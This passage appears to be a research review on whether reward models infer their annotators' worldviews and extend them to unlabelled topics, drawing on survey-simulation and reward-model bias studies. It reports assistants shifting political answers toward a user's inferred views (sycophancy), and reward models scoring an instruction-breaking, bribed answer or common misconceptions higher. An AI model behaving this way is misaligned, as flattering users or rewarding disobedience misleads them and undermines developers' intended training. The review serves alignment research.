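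The calculation makes the inference look easier than it is. It allows only two possible groups, but many kinds of people could produce the same average. To tell them apart, a reasoner needs a pattern across different kinds of comparison, such as the one Sap and colleagues found, where conservatives were more lenient about some posts and stricter about others.

The PRISM regression also uses ratings rather than choices. If women rate every answer 3.2 points lower than men do, both groups still choose the same answer from every pair, and a reward model trained on their choices learns nothing about the difference. Choices reveal the group only if the groups rank answers differently. If one group preferred the more formal answer 51% of the time and another 49%, someone could identify the right group from 10,000 of its independent labels about 98% of the time. The regression doesn't show whether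 real groups differ even that much in their choices. It also combines unguided conversations with value-laden ones, so it can't show whether groups differ on ordinary subjects.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Annotators disagree a lot even on harmless subjects. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 unguided PRISM prompts with two answers each and had new participants rate the answers after either reading or hearing them. For text, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74. Much of a single rating is therefore personal taste or noise, and the experiment can't fully separate the two because nobody rated the same answer twice.

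Random noise in the labels weakens the evidence about annotators without removing it. If half of all labels are coin flips, a group that would otherwise choose the formal recipe 55% of the time chooses it 52.5% of the time, and a reasoner needs about four times as many labels to reach the same confidence. Preference datasets are often large enough to make up for that.

A more serious objection is that some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base this argument on decades of survey research, including Converse's finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again. In PRISM, they found a participant who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged that in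 25 of them the person had no real preference. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, rather than from PRISM. The researchers repeatedly simulated panels of five annotators and compared the majority verdicts of panels drawn from everyone with those of panels drawn only from the more consistent half. According to an appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came from the less consistent half. Since keeping the less consistent half also changes many verdicts, much of the effect may come from restricting the panels to half of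 the annotators, whichever half is kept.

The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. For each annotator, it compares how much ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts. It doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt, so an annotator who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could count as inconsistent.

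With that caveat, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. If this difference reflects noise, the noise is biased toward lower harm ratings, so collecting more labels won't remove it. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would infer a more permissive population than one trained only on the more consistent annotators. Demographic differences don't seem to explain the bias. Race, gender, age and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, although with 97 annotators, that analysis could have missed a small effect.

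How researchers present a question can also create differences. PluriHarms contains two requests for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider them equivalent. The average harm rating was about 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, participants rated the second answer they saw 2.6 points higher than the first. Readers and listeners agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. Part of that disagreement is random, since even an average over nine raters is imprecise. But anyone comparing a group that read the answers with a group that heard them could easily mistake the effect of the format for a difference in values.

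Using the same format for both groups makes their labels easier to compare, but a reward model is usually trained on only one pool of labels. Unless it had learned from pretraining how the format affects people's choices, it would attribute the effect to the annotators themselves. Annotators may also understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Such interpretations would be stable and could vary between groups, so they could help identify which group gave the labels even if both groups had the same values.

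People's explanations also suggest that values play a limited part in their choices. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons that PRISM participants gave for their preferences in values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values didn't rise steadily as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. People may not notice or admit that their values influenced them, and someone may call an answer helpful partly because they agree with it. But if values are seldom the main reason even in these conversations, they probably matter even less when people choose between recipes.

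Even a label that depends on values can leave those values unclear. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore stressed accurate and verifiable information, while the one from China stressed public safety and social order. The two might disagree about a law that protected public order by restricting accurate reporting, but a reward model could not predict that from their shared answer on misinformation.

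## Can language models predict people's other opinions from a few?

Even if labels clearly identified the annotators, a reward model would need its base model's knowledge of what such people think about other subjects. Researchers usually measure this knowledge by giving a language model some facts about a person or group and comparing its predictions of their other opinions with real survey answers.

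### From known opinions to unknown ones

In *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a small chat model, Llama 2 7B, a survey question with the answer filled in, for example that science has had a mostly positive effect on society. They then asked it about another subject, such as how worried it was about climate change. They compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers with the answers of real respondents who held the first opinion, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when the two distributions are identical.

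Each known opinion was for or against one of five things, including gun control and same-sex marriage, which made ten cases. The model had to predict answers on 20 other topics. Average similarity was 0.36 when the model received no opinion and 0.41 when it received one. Spreading the probability evenly over all the answers would have scored 0.31. One opinion therefore helped only a little, and in one case it made the prediction slightly worse.

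The reported improvement of up to 52% comes from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had the model write several responses about the known topic, used a reward model to pick the one that most strongly supported the known opinion, and trained the model on it. After three rounds, average similarity on the other topics was 0.53. They concluded that the model already contained the correlations between opinions, since the training never mentioned those other topics. But training might also have made the model's answers more like people's in general. Comparing each trained model with people who hold the opposite opinion would show how much of the gain came from the specific opinion it was trained on.

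In another experiment, the researchers gave the model three opinions and trained it to match real answers on a separate set of topics. Similarity reached 0.71, compared with 0.39 from prompting alone. It was 0.76 for the most common combinations of known topics and 0.64 for the rarest, so the model was less accurate where it had fewer training examples.

Larger models predict much better when they have more answers. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models a Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions and had them predict whether the politician agreed with a statement about values, such as that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. Across 192 members of parliament and seven statements, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were right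 64%, 84% and 89% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 62% of the time.

The base versions of the two smaller models scored only 49% and 55%. The larger of them still reached 82% on redistribution, so its low overall score may be due more to the task format than to the politics. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on a survey about economics. The base models were better at answering as individual respondents, while the post-trained versions were generally better at stating how a group's answers would divide.

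Elected politicians are probably the easiest people to predict, since Converse found that the opinions of congressional candidates were much more closely linked than those of voters. For *PrimeX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) asked 858 US residents about food and medicine, economic inequality, and life in 2050. They also gave them a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is, for example, good or safe. People who saw the world as good were more likely to expect children to have a better standard of living in the future. The correlation of 0.34 was among the strongest they highlighted, but it means that the belief accounts for only about 11% of the variation in answers. Adding people's questionnaire answers and written explanations to a model's description of them could improve its predictions of their other opinions.

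### Descriptions inferred from ratings and choices

A reward model learns from judgments of texts rather than from stated opinions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a person's past ratings reveal values that predict new ones. One language model reads some of the ratings and writes a value profile, a short text describing values that would explain them. Another model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, reads the profile and predicts the person's remaining ratings. The usefulness of a profile is then

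information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it

where the loss is the same logarithmic penalty as in reward-model training, applied to the person's actual ratings. The same formula measures the usefulness of demographics or of the raw ratings.

In four large datasets, covering US opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings. Adding demographics generally gave a small gain that was not statistically significant. Profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, but not in the US opinion survey, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Sorting everyone into just two groups by profile sometimes kept more than half of the usable information (60% for toxicity ratings and 51% for survey opinions). However, the old and new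 ratings always came from the same task, so the study doesn't show whether someone's toxicity ratings predict their politics.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, started from preference labels. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two answers a user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
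2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a written description of the user.
3. With the persona as context, the method selects the user's most informative past choices and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers tested the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous chatbots. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the method raised accuracy from 57% to 62% on Chatbot Arena and from 54% to 57% on PRISM. Most of the gain seems to have come from the users' past choices. Without a persona, past choices gave 62% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. The persona alone gave 54% on both, no better than giving the judge no information about the user. Personas alone helped a smaller Llama model somewhat.

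An ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's labels without information about individual users, was more accurate than all of these prompts, scoring 71% on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM. Adding personas changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

The personas also contain little about politics. When Ryan and colleagues grouped those from Chatbot Arena by theme, the largest group, with 93 personas, was about analytical depth, and the next largest was about structured information. Only eight personas were in the group about social and environmental concerns. A model that infers a persona from everyday preference labels may therefore learn mostly what kind of answer people like, which is little help in predicting their views on immigration.

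### How much of the difference between groups do models recover?

A model could predict a population's answers well without knowing how its groups differ. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model knows these differences. They trained two small Qwen models on Pew Research Center survey answers, each marked with the respondent's political party, and tested the models on new questions. For each question, the model lists up to four beliefs that people might hold, estimates how common each belief is and which parties its holders belong to, and predicts how those holders would answer. Combining these estimates gives a prediction for each party.

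The measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (gain in log score from using party in the model's predictions) / (the same gain computed from people's real answers)

The log score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. A rate of 1 means the model captures all the differences between parties, and 0 means it predicts the same answers for every party. A negative rate means using party makes the predictions worse. The model with 4 billion parameters reached 0.56, and the one with 2 billion reached 0.13. On questions where the groups were countries, the rates were 0.13 and 0.03.

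Knowing someone's party often gave little information about their answer. The average was 0.035 bits, which is how much party would give about a yes-or-no question if there were two parties of equal size and 61% of one and 39% of the other said yes.

In the same example, exaggerating the gap between groups lowers the recovery rate more than understating it. If a model predicts 55% and 45%, less than half the true gap, its recovery rate is still about 0.70. If it predicts 72% and 28%, twice the true gap, the rate is about −0.15, and at 80% and 20% it is −2.9. A model that more than doubles the gap would predict better if it made the same prediction for every group.

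### Opinions that hang together too tightly

Exaggeration is common when language models play survey respondents. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, told three models to answer as people with a given age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows results for a survey on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, where 1 is the value for real respondents:

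| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The simulated public's opinions are closer in consistency to those of Converse's candidates than to those of his voters. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated this consistency the most, but it also answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

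Adding randomness or telling the models to avoid stereotypes weakened the correlations, but mainly by making the answers unstable. When real people depart from their party's line, they mostly do so again when asked ten days later. Bang and colleagues then wrote such lasting departures into the descriptions, adding more for people who follow politics less. After adjustments to match each party's overall answers, Qwen's correlations between subjects came within about 10% of the human level, and its answers were nearly as stable as people's. This showed that the model could represent loosely connected opinions, though it didn't by default.

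In *Answering the persona, not the person*, a European study, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar pattern with much richer descriptions. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real ones in 28 countries, using details that included their personal values. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers to 15 attitude questions. Measured on the same scale, the figure was 47% with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real answers varied along almost ten independent dimensions, and simulated ones along about five. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for a description, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the answer of the person described.

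Losing individual differences matters less for a reward model than for a survey, because a reward model gives one score for the whole pool of annotators. Exaggerated differences between groups are a more serious problem, because they can change that score a lot. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. In the most extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. None of the models predicted individuals better than the best simple statistical method based on demographics. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

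Language models understate the variety of opinion in some groups more than in others. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that simulated answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the spread of real ones, compared with 70 to 87% for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. It also found that general post-training reduces the spread further. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found too much agreement within simulated American groups. On abortion, more than 95% of people gave the same answer in 40% of real demographic subgroups, compared with 80% of the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

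Models also exaggerate when they judge texts, a task closer to an annotator's work. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how human experts and language models labeled 9,830 news articles as left, center or right. It estimated how much an article's sentiment toward a topic changed its label. For partisan topics, the effect was roughly two to three times as large for untuned models as for the experts. For example, moving from fairly negative to fairly positive sentiment about Donald Trump shifted the experts' labels to the right by 0.14 of a category, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.26 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.32. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the experts' labels reduced its shift to 0.16. The Llama result is weaker evidence because Llama also produced the sentiment scores, so any quirks in how it reads an article could affect both the scores and its labels.

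### From a stereotype to a score

A reward model that used this kind of knowledge would apply a stereotype of its annotators to new topics. Suppose the annotators would favor one answer about immigration 57% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers' scores should then differ by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. If the reward model's stereotype implies 80%, the scores differ by ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, which makes the assistant's incentive to argue that side about five times as strong as the annotators' views justify.

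Chatterjee's result suggests that human labels can correct an exaggerated link, at least on the task the labels cover. In a domain without labels, errors could remain after training and go unnoticed.

Survey simulations usually specify exactly who the respondent is, whereas a reward model would have to infer who its annotators are from weak clues. Its uncertainty about them could limit the damage by pulling its scores back toward the middle, but a trained model might not keep track of that uncertainty.

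### Inference that nobody asked for

In most of these studies, researchers ask the model to predict what someone thinks or to answer as that person, but reward models receive no such instruction.

Assistants sometimes respond to clues about people without being asked to imitate them. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short biography of the user and then asked political questions. In all eight models with usable data, answers moved toward the user's stated ideology. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Even without a biography, replacing one side's vocabulary with the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", reversed which side the model supported in 17% of matched pairs for open-weight models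 and 4% for closed ones.

These results show that a political label can affect a model's answers on many subjects even when the model isn't asked to predict the user's views. They don't show that the model can infer the label from unrelated choices. The label was also in the model's input, whereas a reward model scoring an immigration answer is given only the prompt and the answer. Anything it has inferred about its annotators must therefore already be stored in its weights.

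Ordinary training may not teach a model to tell different kinds of people apart. Li and colleagues' method explicitly uses Bayes' rule to estimate which belief produced each choice. They tested this step on an artificial task in which simulated people picked objects from pictures according to fixed rules, and each person had a label that matched their rule 70% of the time. The recovery rate was 0.83 with the step, but fell to zero when they removed it and linked each choice only to the person's label. The training method and the task both differ from reward modeling, so the result is only suggestive. But it shows that a model can learn from people's choices without learning to distinguish between kinds of people, even when it has labels that would help.

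## What opinions do reward models show on topics outside their training labels?

Researchers can also test finished reward models directly by having them score answers on subjects their labels did not cover and comparing the results. These tests have found clear leanings, but it is much harder to tell whose leanings they are.

### An early clue from assistants

The first large-scale evidence came from assistants. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had a language model write questions that would separate, for example, liberals from conservatives, and people checked a sample. They then asked these questions of models of seven sizes with different amounts of training on human feedback. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, this training made the models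 more likely to endorse both liberal and conservative opinions, but especially liberal ones. It also moved them toward Eastern religions and virtue ethics, although the annotators may never have judged an answer about either.

Perez and colleagues suggested that the models were sycophantic, giving whatever answer the user seemed to want. To test this, they generated 10,000 biographies of liberal and conservative users and put one before each political question. Larger models tended to match the user's politics, but the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to this tendency, so sycophancy alone doesn't easily explain a shift that such training caused. It could explain why both kinds of opinion became more common, but a net move to the left would also require the models to treat an unidentified user as left-leaning.

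Another explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that annotators rewarded nice and helpful answers, so the model learned to answer every question as a nice and helpful person would, using stereotypes about what such people believe. As in the worldview hypothesis, the model extrapolates from a type of person, but that person is the ideal writer of the answers, not the annotator who chose between them. The two can hold very different opinions, because people of any politics can prefer helpful answers.

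Newer studies of assistants leave both explanations open. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left by default. When the person asking was a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right, and rightward shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones. The default answers may therefore already suit a left-leaning questioner. But the same asymmetry could arise because a model that starts on the left has further to move to match a conservative than to match a liberal.

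Part of the political lean may also arise before any human feedback. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning too, though generally less so than those of conversational models. An assistant's opinions depend on the base model, the sample answers used in fine-tuning, the reward model and the user's question. Scoring statements with the reward model alone removes some of these influences.

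### A political lean from factual labels

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

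Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models. But the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not explain the wider gap.

Next, the researchers trained reward models on facts. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and used four datasets: scientific questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple true and false statements written by language models. In each training pair, the true statement or correct answer was the preferred one. The researchers found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found. They trained each base model on each dataset five times, using a different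 split of the data each time.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean usually grew with model size, as the third claim of the hypothesis would predict. However, Fulay and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the smallest model but used a more restricted method for the two larger ones, so the difference in training may explain some of the trend.

The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall gap between right- and left-leaning statements and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the gap for that topic, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements score higher:

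| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation in both groups, although the gap for the ordinary models is small enough to be due to chance. On the death penalty, the direction reversed only in the truth-trained models.

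To test whether wording could explain the lean, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same factual data, using only single words and sequences of two or three words as input. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, this classifier would also lean left. When trained on the statements written by language models, it showed a lean similar to the reward models', so wording is the most likely explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to the reward models' results.

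### Why the result is hard to interpret

This result is the most suggestive evidence for the hypothesis from any test of reward models. Training on correct answers about science produced a fairly consistent left-leaning bias on politics, a subject the researchers had taken care to remove from the data. An ideal reasoner could arrive at the same bias by inferring that someone who prefers correct answers about science probably also holds left-leaning views.

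The labels recorded facts, and conservative fact-checkers would have produced the same labels as liberal ones, so there were no annotators' tastes to infer. If rewarding accuracy is enough to move a reward model to the left, then a left-leaning reward model is poor evidence of left-leaning annotators, because annotators of any politics usually prefer accurate answers. In that case, replacing liberal annotators with conservative ones might leave much of the lean in place.

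Expert consensus can explain at most part of the truth-trained models' left lean. Some left-leaning statements may be closer to that consensus, and a model trained to reward truth should then prefer them without inferring its annotators' worldview. But the models leaned only slightly left on climate change, the obvious case. They leaned furthest left on labor unions, where most of the disagreement is about values and contested economics.

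Tone could also explain the lean. In the clean-energy example, one statement describes benefits and the other is a complaint about waste. If left-leaning statements sound more constructive throughout the dataset, and true statements resemble them in some way that short word sequences don't capture, that resemblance alone could produce the lean. The left-leaning statements also expressed their side more clearly. A small language model gave them an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues found a few conservative statements written in a style more typical of the left.

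The factual labels must have contributed to the left lean, because a reward model's new last layer starts with random weights. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that swapping the labels for good and bad answers would flip the results. A base model can associate true statements with left-leaning ones, but training has to determine whether those statements score high or low. One test would be to train the same models to prefer falsehoods, which should reverse the lean if it came from this association.

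### Scores that favor a familiar kind of writer

Clymer and colleagues studied the broader question of what a reward model learns when its labels fit several rules equally well. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a base model now several generations old.

Many of the results looked excellent. For example, after training only on Python programming problems, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. It had apparently learned a general idea of what makes an answer good.

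Other tests checked whether reward models reward following instructions or behavior that usually goes with it. In a simplified example, the prompt is an instruction to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model that had learned to judge instruction-following would score the lower-case answer higher. In tests like this, a model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions instead scored the disobedient answer higher. It also gave higher scores to answers containing common human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instructions called for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models favor personas that resemble internet text over following instructions.

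They compared the trained model with a rule that needs no preference labels: pick whichever answer the base model considers more probable as text. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%. The rule therefore predicted the model's choices slightly better than instruction-following did, even though the labels were meant to teach instruction-following. Larger models shared more of their mistakes with the rule and, on average, did no better on the tests designed to expose such mistakes.

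The reason for the overlap is unclear. It was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how often the probable answer was the right one in the training data, which suggests the model didn't just learn that probable answers are good. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training more easily picks out features that are common in pretraining data, such as those of a helpful or agreeable person, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

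These results support part of the hypothesis. A reward model's scores on new subjects can follow a type of person instead of the rule the developers intended. But the type seems to have been a familiar kind of writer from the pretraining text, which is closer to Astral Codex Ten's account than to an inference about annotators. Nothing in the labels suggested that whoever chose them would want an assistant to break a rule for $100. A model that had inferred its annotators' preferences would have penalized that answer.

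### Matching reward models to groups of people

Elle asked whose opinions reward models match, using 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and the answers of 60 demographic groups. A reward model doesn't answer surveys, so Elle scored every possible answer to a question and turned the scores into percentages:

P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers to that question

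With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The match between a model and a group is then

match = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

where N is the number of answers to the question. The distance is how far one would have to move the model's percentages along the ordered answers, for instance from "very likely" toward "not at all likely", to turn them into the group's percentages. A match of 1 means that they are identical.

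How closely a reward model's opinions matched people's overall depended mainly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well a model matched them was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was very high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Overall, the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups were among the worst matches.

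There is little evidence that these opinions reflect those of the annotators. At least two of the seven models, Starling and UltraRM, were trained partly or wholly on labels from AI systems. Also, if each model had inferred its own annotators' views, models with different annotators should match different groups, but the order of the groups is stable across models. Three of the seven models come from the same project, though, which probably explains some of the agreement.

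The method may favor certain groups. Suppose a question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the reward model scores the left-leaning one 0.2 higher. The formula turns this into 55% and 45%. A group that is evenly divided is 5 percentage points away from the model, while a group that chose the left-leaning answer 80% of the time is 25 points away. The model therefore matches the divided group better, even though it always ranks the left-leaning answer first. Small score differences will make any reward model resemble groups whose answers are spread out, which may include people with less schooling but probably not people with strong ideologies.

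The same example shows how Elle's result and that of Fulay and colleagues can both be true, even though both studies tested UltraRM and Fulay and colleagues found that it leaned left. Fulay and colleagues measured which of two statements scored higher. Elle measured how closely a whole set of percentages matched a group's, on questions that also covered topics such as science and personal relationships. A consistent but slight preference for left-leaning answers would show up strongly in the first test but barely in the second. The ranking matters more than the match for training an assistant, because it determines which answers become more common.

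### Tests of newer reward models

Researchers have examined newer models since Elle's 2024 experiments. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) based its test on ten questions from the World Values Survey that divide people along two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put more weight on quality of life. GPT-4o answered real users' questions in ways that implied opposite values, then rewrote the answers in 16 styles that varied in length, warmth, confidence and reading difficulty.

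Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges chose between the answers. With no information about the user, all six leaned strongly toward secular answers and moderately toward self-expression. For example, they favored answers that gave God little importance and answers that expressed little national pride. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Since Ghate and colleagues varied style separately from values, a preference for long or formal answers can't explain why the models favored secular ones.

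This leaning is much clearer than any in Elle's matches, and it points away from the less educated Southerners. It also differs from world opinion, since only 29% of the survey's 94,000 respondents combined secular and self-expression values, while 41% combined traditional and survival values. But the four judges leaned the same way as the two models with reward-model training on a particular set of annotators' labels, even though the judges had no such training. The shared leaning therefore more likely comes from something common to modern language models than from the annotators of any one reward model.

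Sometimes a reward model's scores suggest an opinion that its annotators almost certainly didn't hold. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score thousands of things, people and ideas as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They compared the models' rankings with one based on the votes of 12,515 internet users on pairs of the same items. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the users, and 0.55 between two models.

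The largest disagreements involved sex and identity. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th among the internet users but around 6,600th on average among the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to avoid harm. If mentions of a group appear mostly in offensive answers, which annotators rightly reject, the reward model may learn to lower the score of the mention itself. The model would then be extrapolating from a surface feature of those answers, since a model that had inferred the annotators' objection to prejudice would not penalize the mention. But the internet users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items.

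If reward models infer a worldview, their opinions should also be consistent across related subjects. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained assistants, and studied five leading reward models closely. One test gave the models two continuations of a short text, one that expressed a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The leading models favored the contradicting continuation for race and religion but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. Among the 24 models with published scores on a standard benchmark, those with higher scores avoided racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but tended to avoid gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

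People who reject racial stereotypes probably tend to reject gender stereotypes too. A reward model that had inferred from its labels that its annotators were such people should therefore reject both. It seems more likely that the split arises because the model learned separately about the subjects that safety training covers most explicitly, and kept associations from pretraining on the rest. This is uncertain, because many stereotypes about professions are mild and annotators who object to racism might not mind them.

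Some of the opinions in these newer tests could come straight from labels on the same subjects rather than from extrapolation, because the preference data behind most public reward models may well include answers about religion, race or gender. The factual experiment largely avoided this problem because Fulay and colleagues searched their training data for political content.

### Do the opinions reach the assistant?

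Ryan, Held and Yang tested the Starling reward model's opinions of countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the 20 or so countries that also appeared in Gallup polls of Americans, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll.

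Starling's training used AI feedback, so the close match with American opinion can't simply reflect the views of American annotators. The match may reflect what an AI annotator had absorbed from English-language text. The assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries much like other assistants built on the same base model, and its ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's. Ryan, Held and Yang concluded that the reward model's opinions on questions like these have little influence if the questions don't come up during training.

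On survey questions asked in seven countries, turning base models into assistants generally increased their agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. But this comparison includes all training after the base model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, got a different result when the training questions were political. They built a reward from 89 separately scored behaviors, then raised the weight on making conservative arguments and lowered the weight on making liberal ones by the same amount. For each question, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned an assistant on those answers. All three assistants they trained became more conservative, both on the training topics and on held-out political topics.

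The two studies are compatible. Starling's assistant probably rarely had to rank countries during training, so the reward model's views on countries rarely affected which answers scored highly. Gaebler and colleagues' assistants were trained on political questions throughout, and the reward explicitly favored one side. Their result shows that a rewarded leaning can spread from some political topics to others, which are much more closely related than recipes and immigration.

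## Do those opinions come from the annotators or from the base model?

A reward model's opinions may come from its base model rather than its annotators. Some researchers have tested this by training different base models on the same labels. Others have changed the annotators, which tests the worldview hypothesis more directly.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search in 2025. The method takes a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The search therefore always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, including ones that no researcher would have thought to test.

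The method revealed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama, Meta's family, gave them to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

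Christian and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and the other covers communion, relationships with others (such as "love" and "friends"). They asked 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 of the question about the worst.

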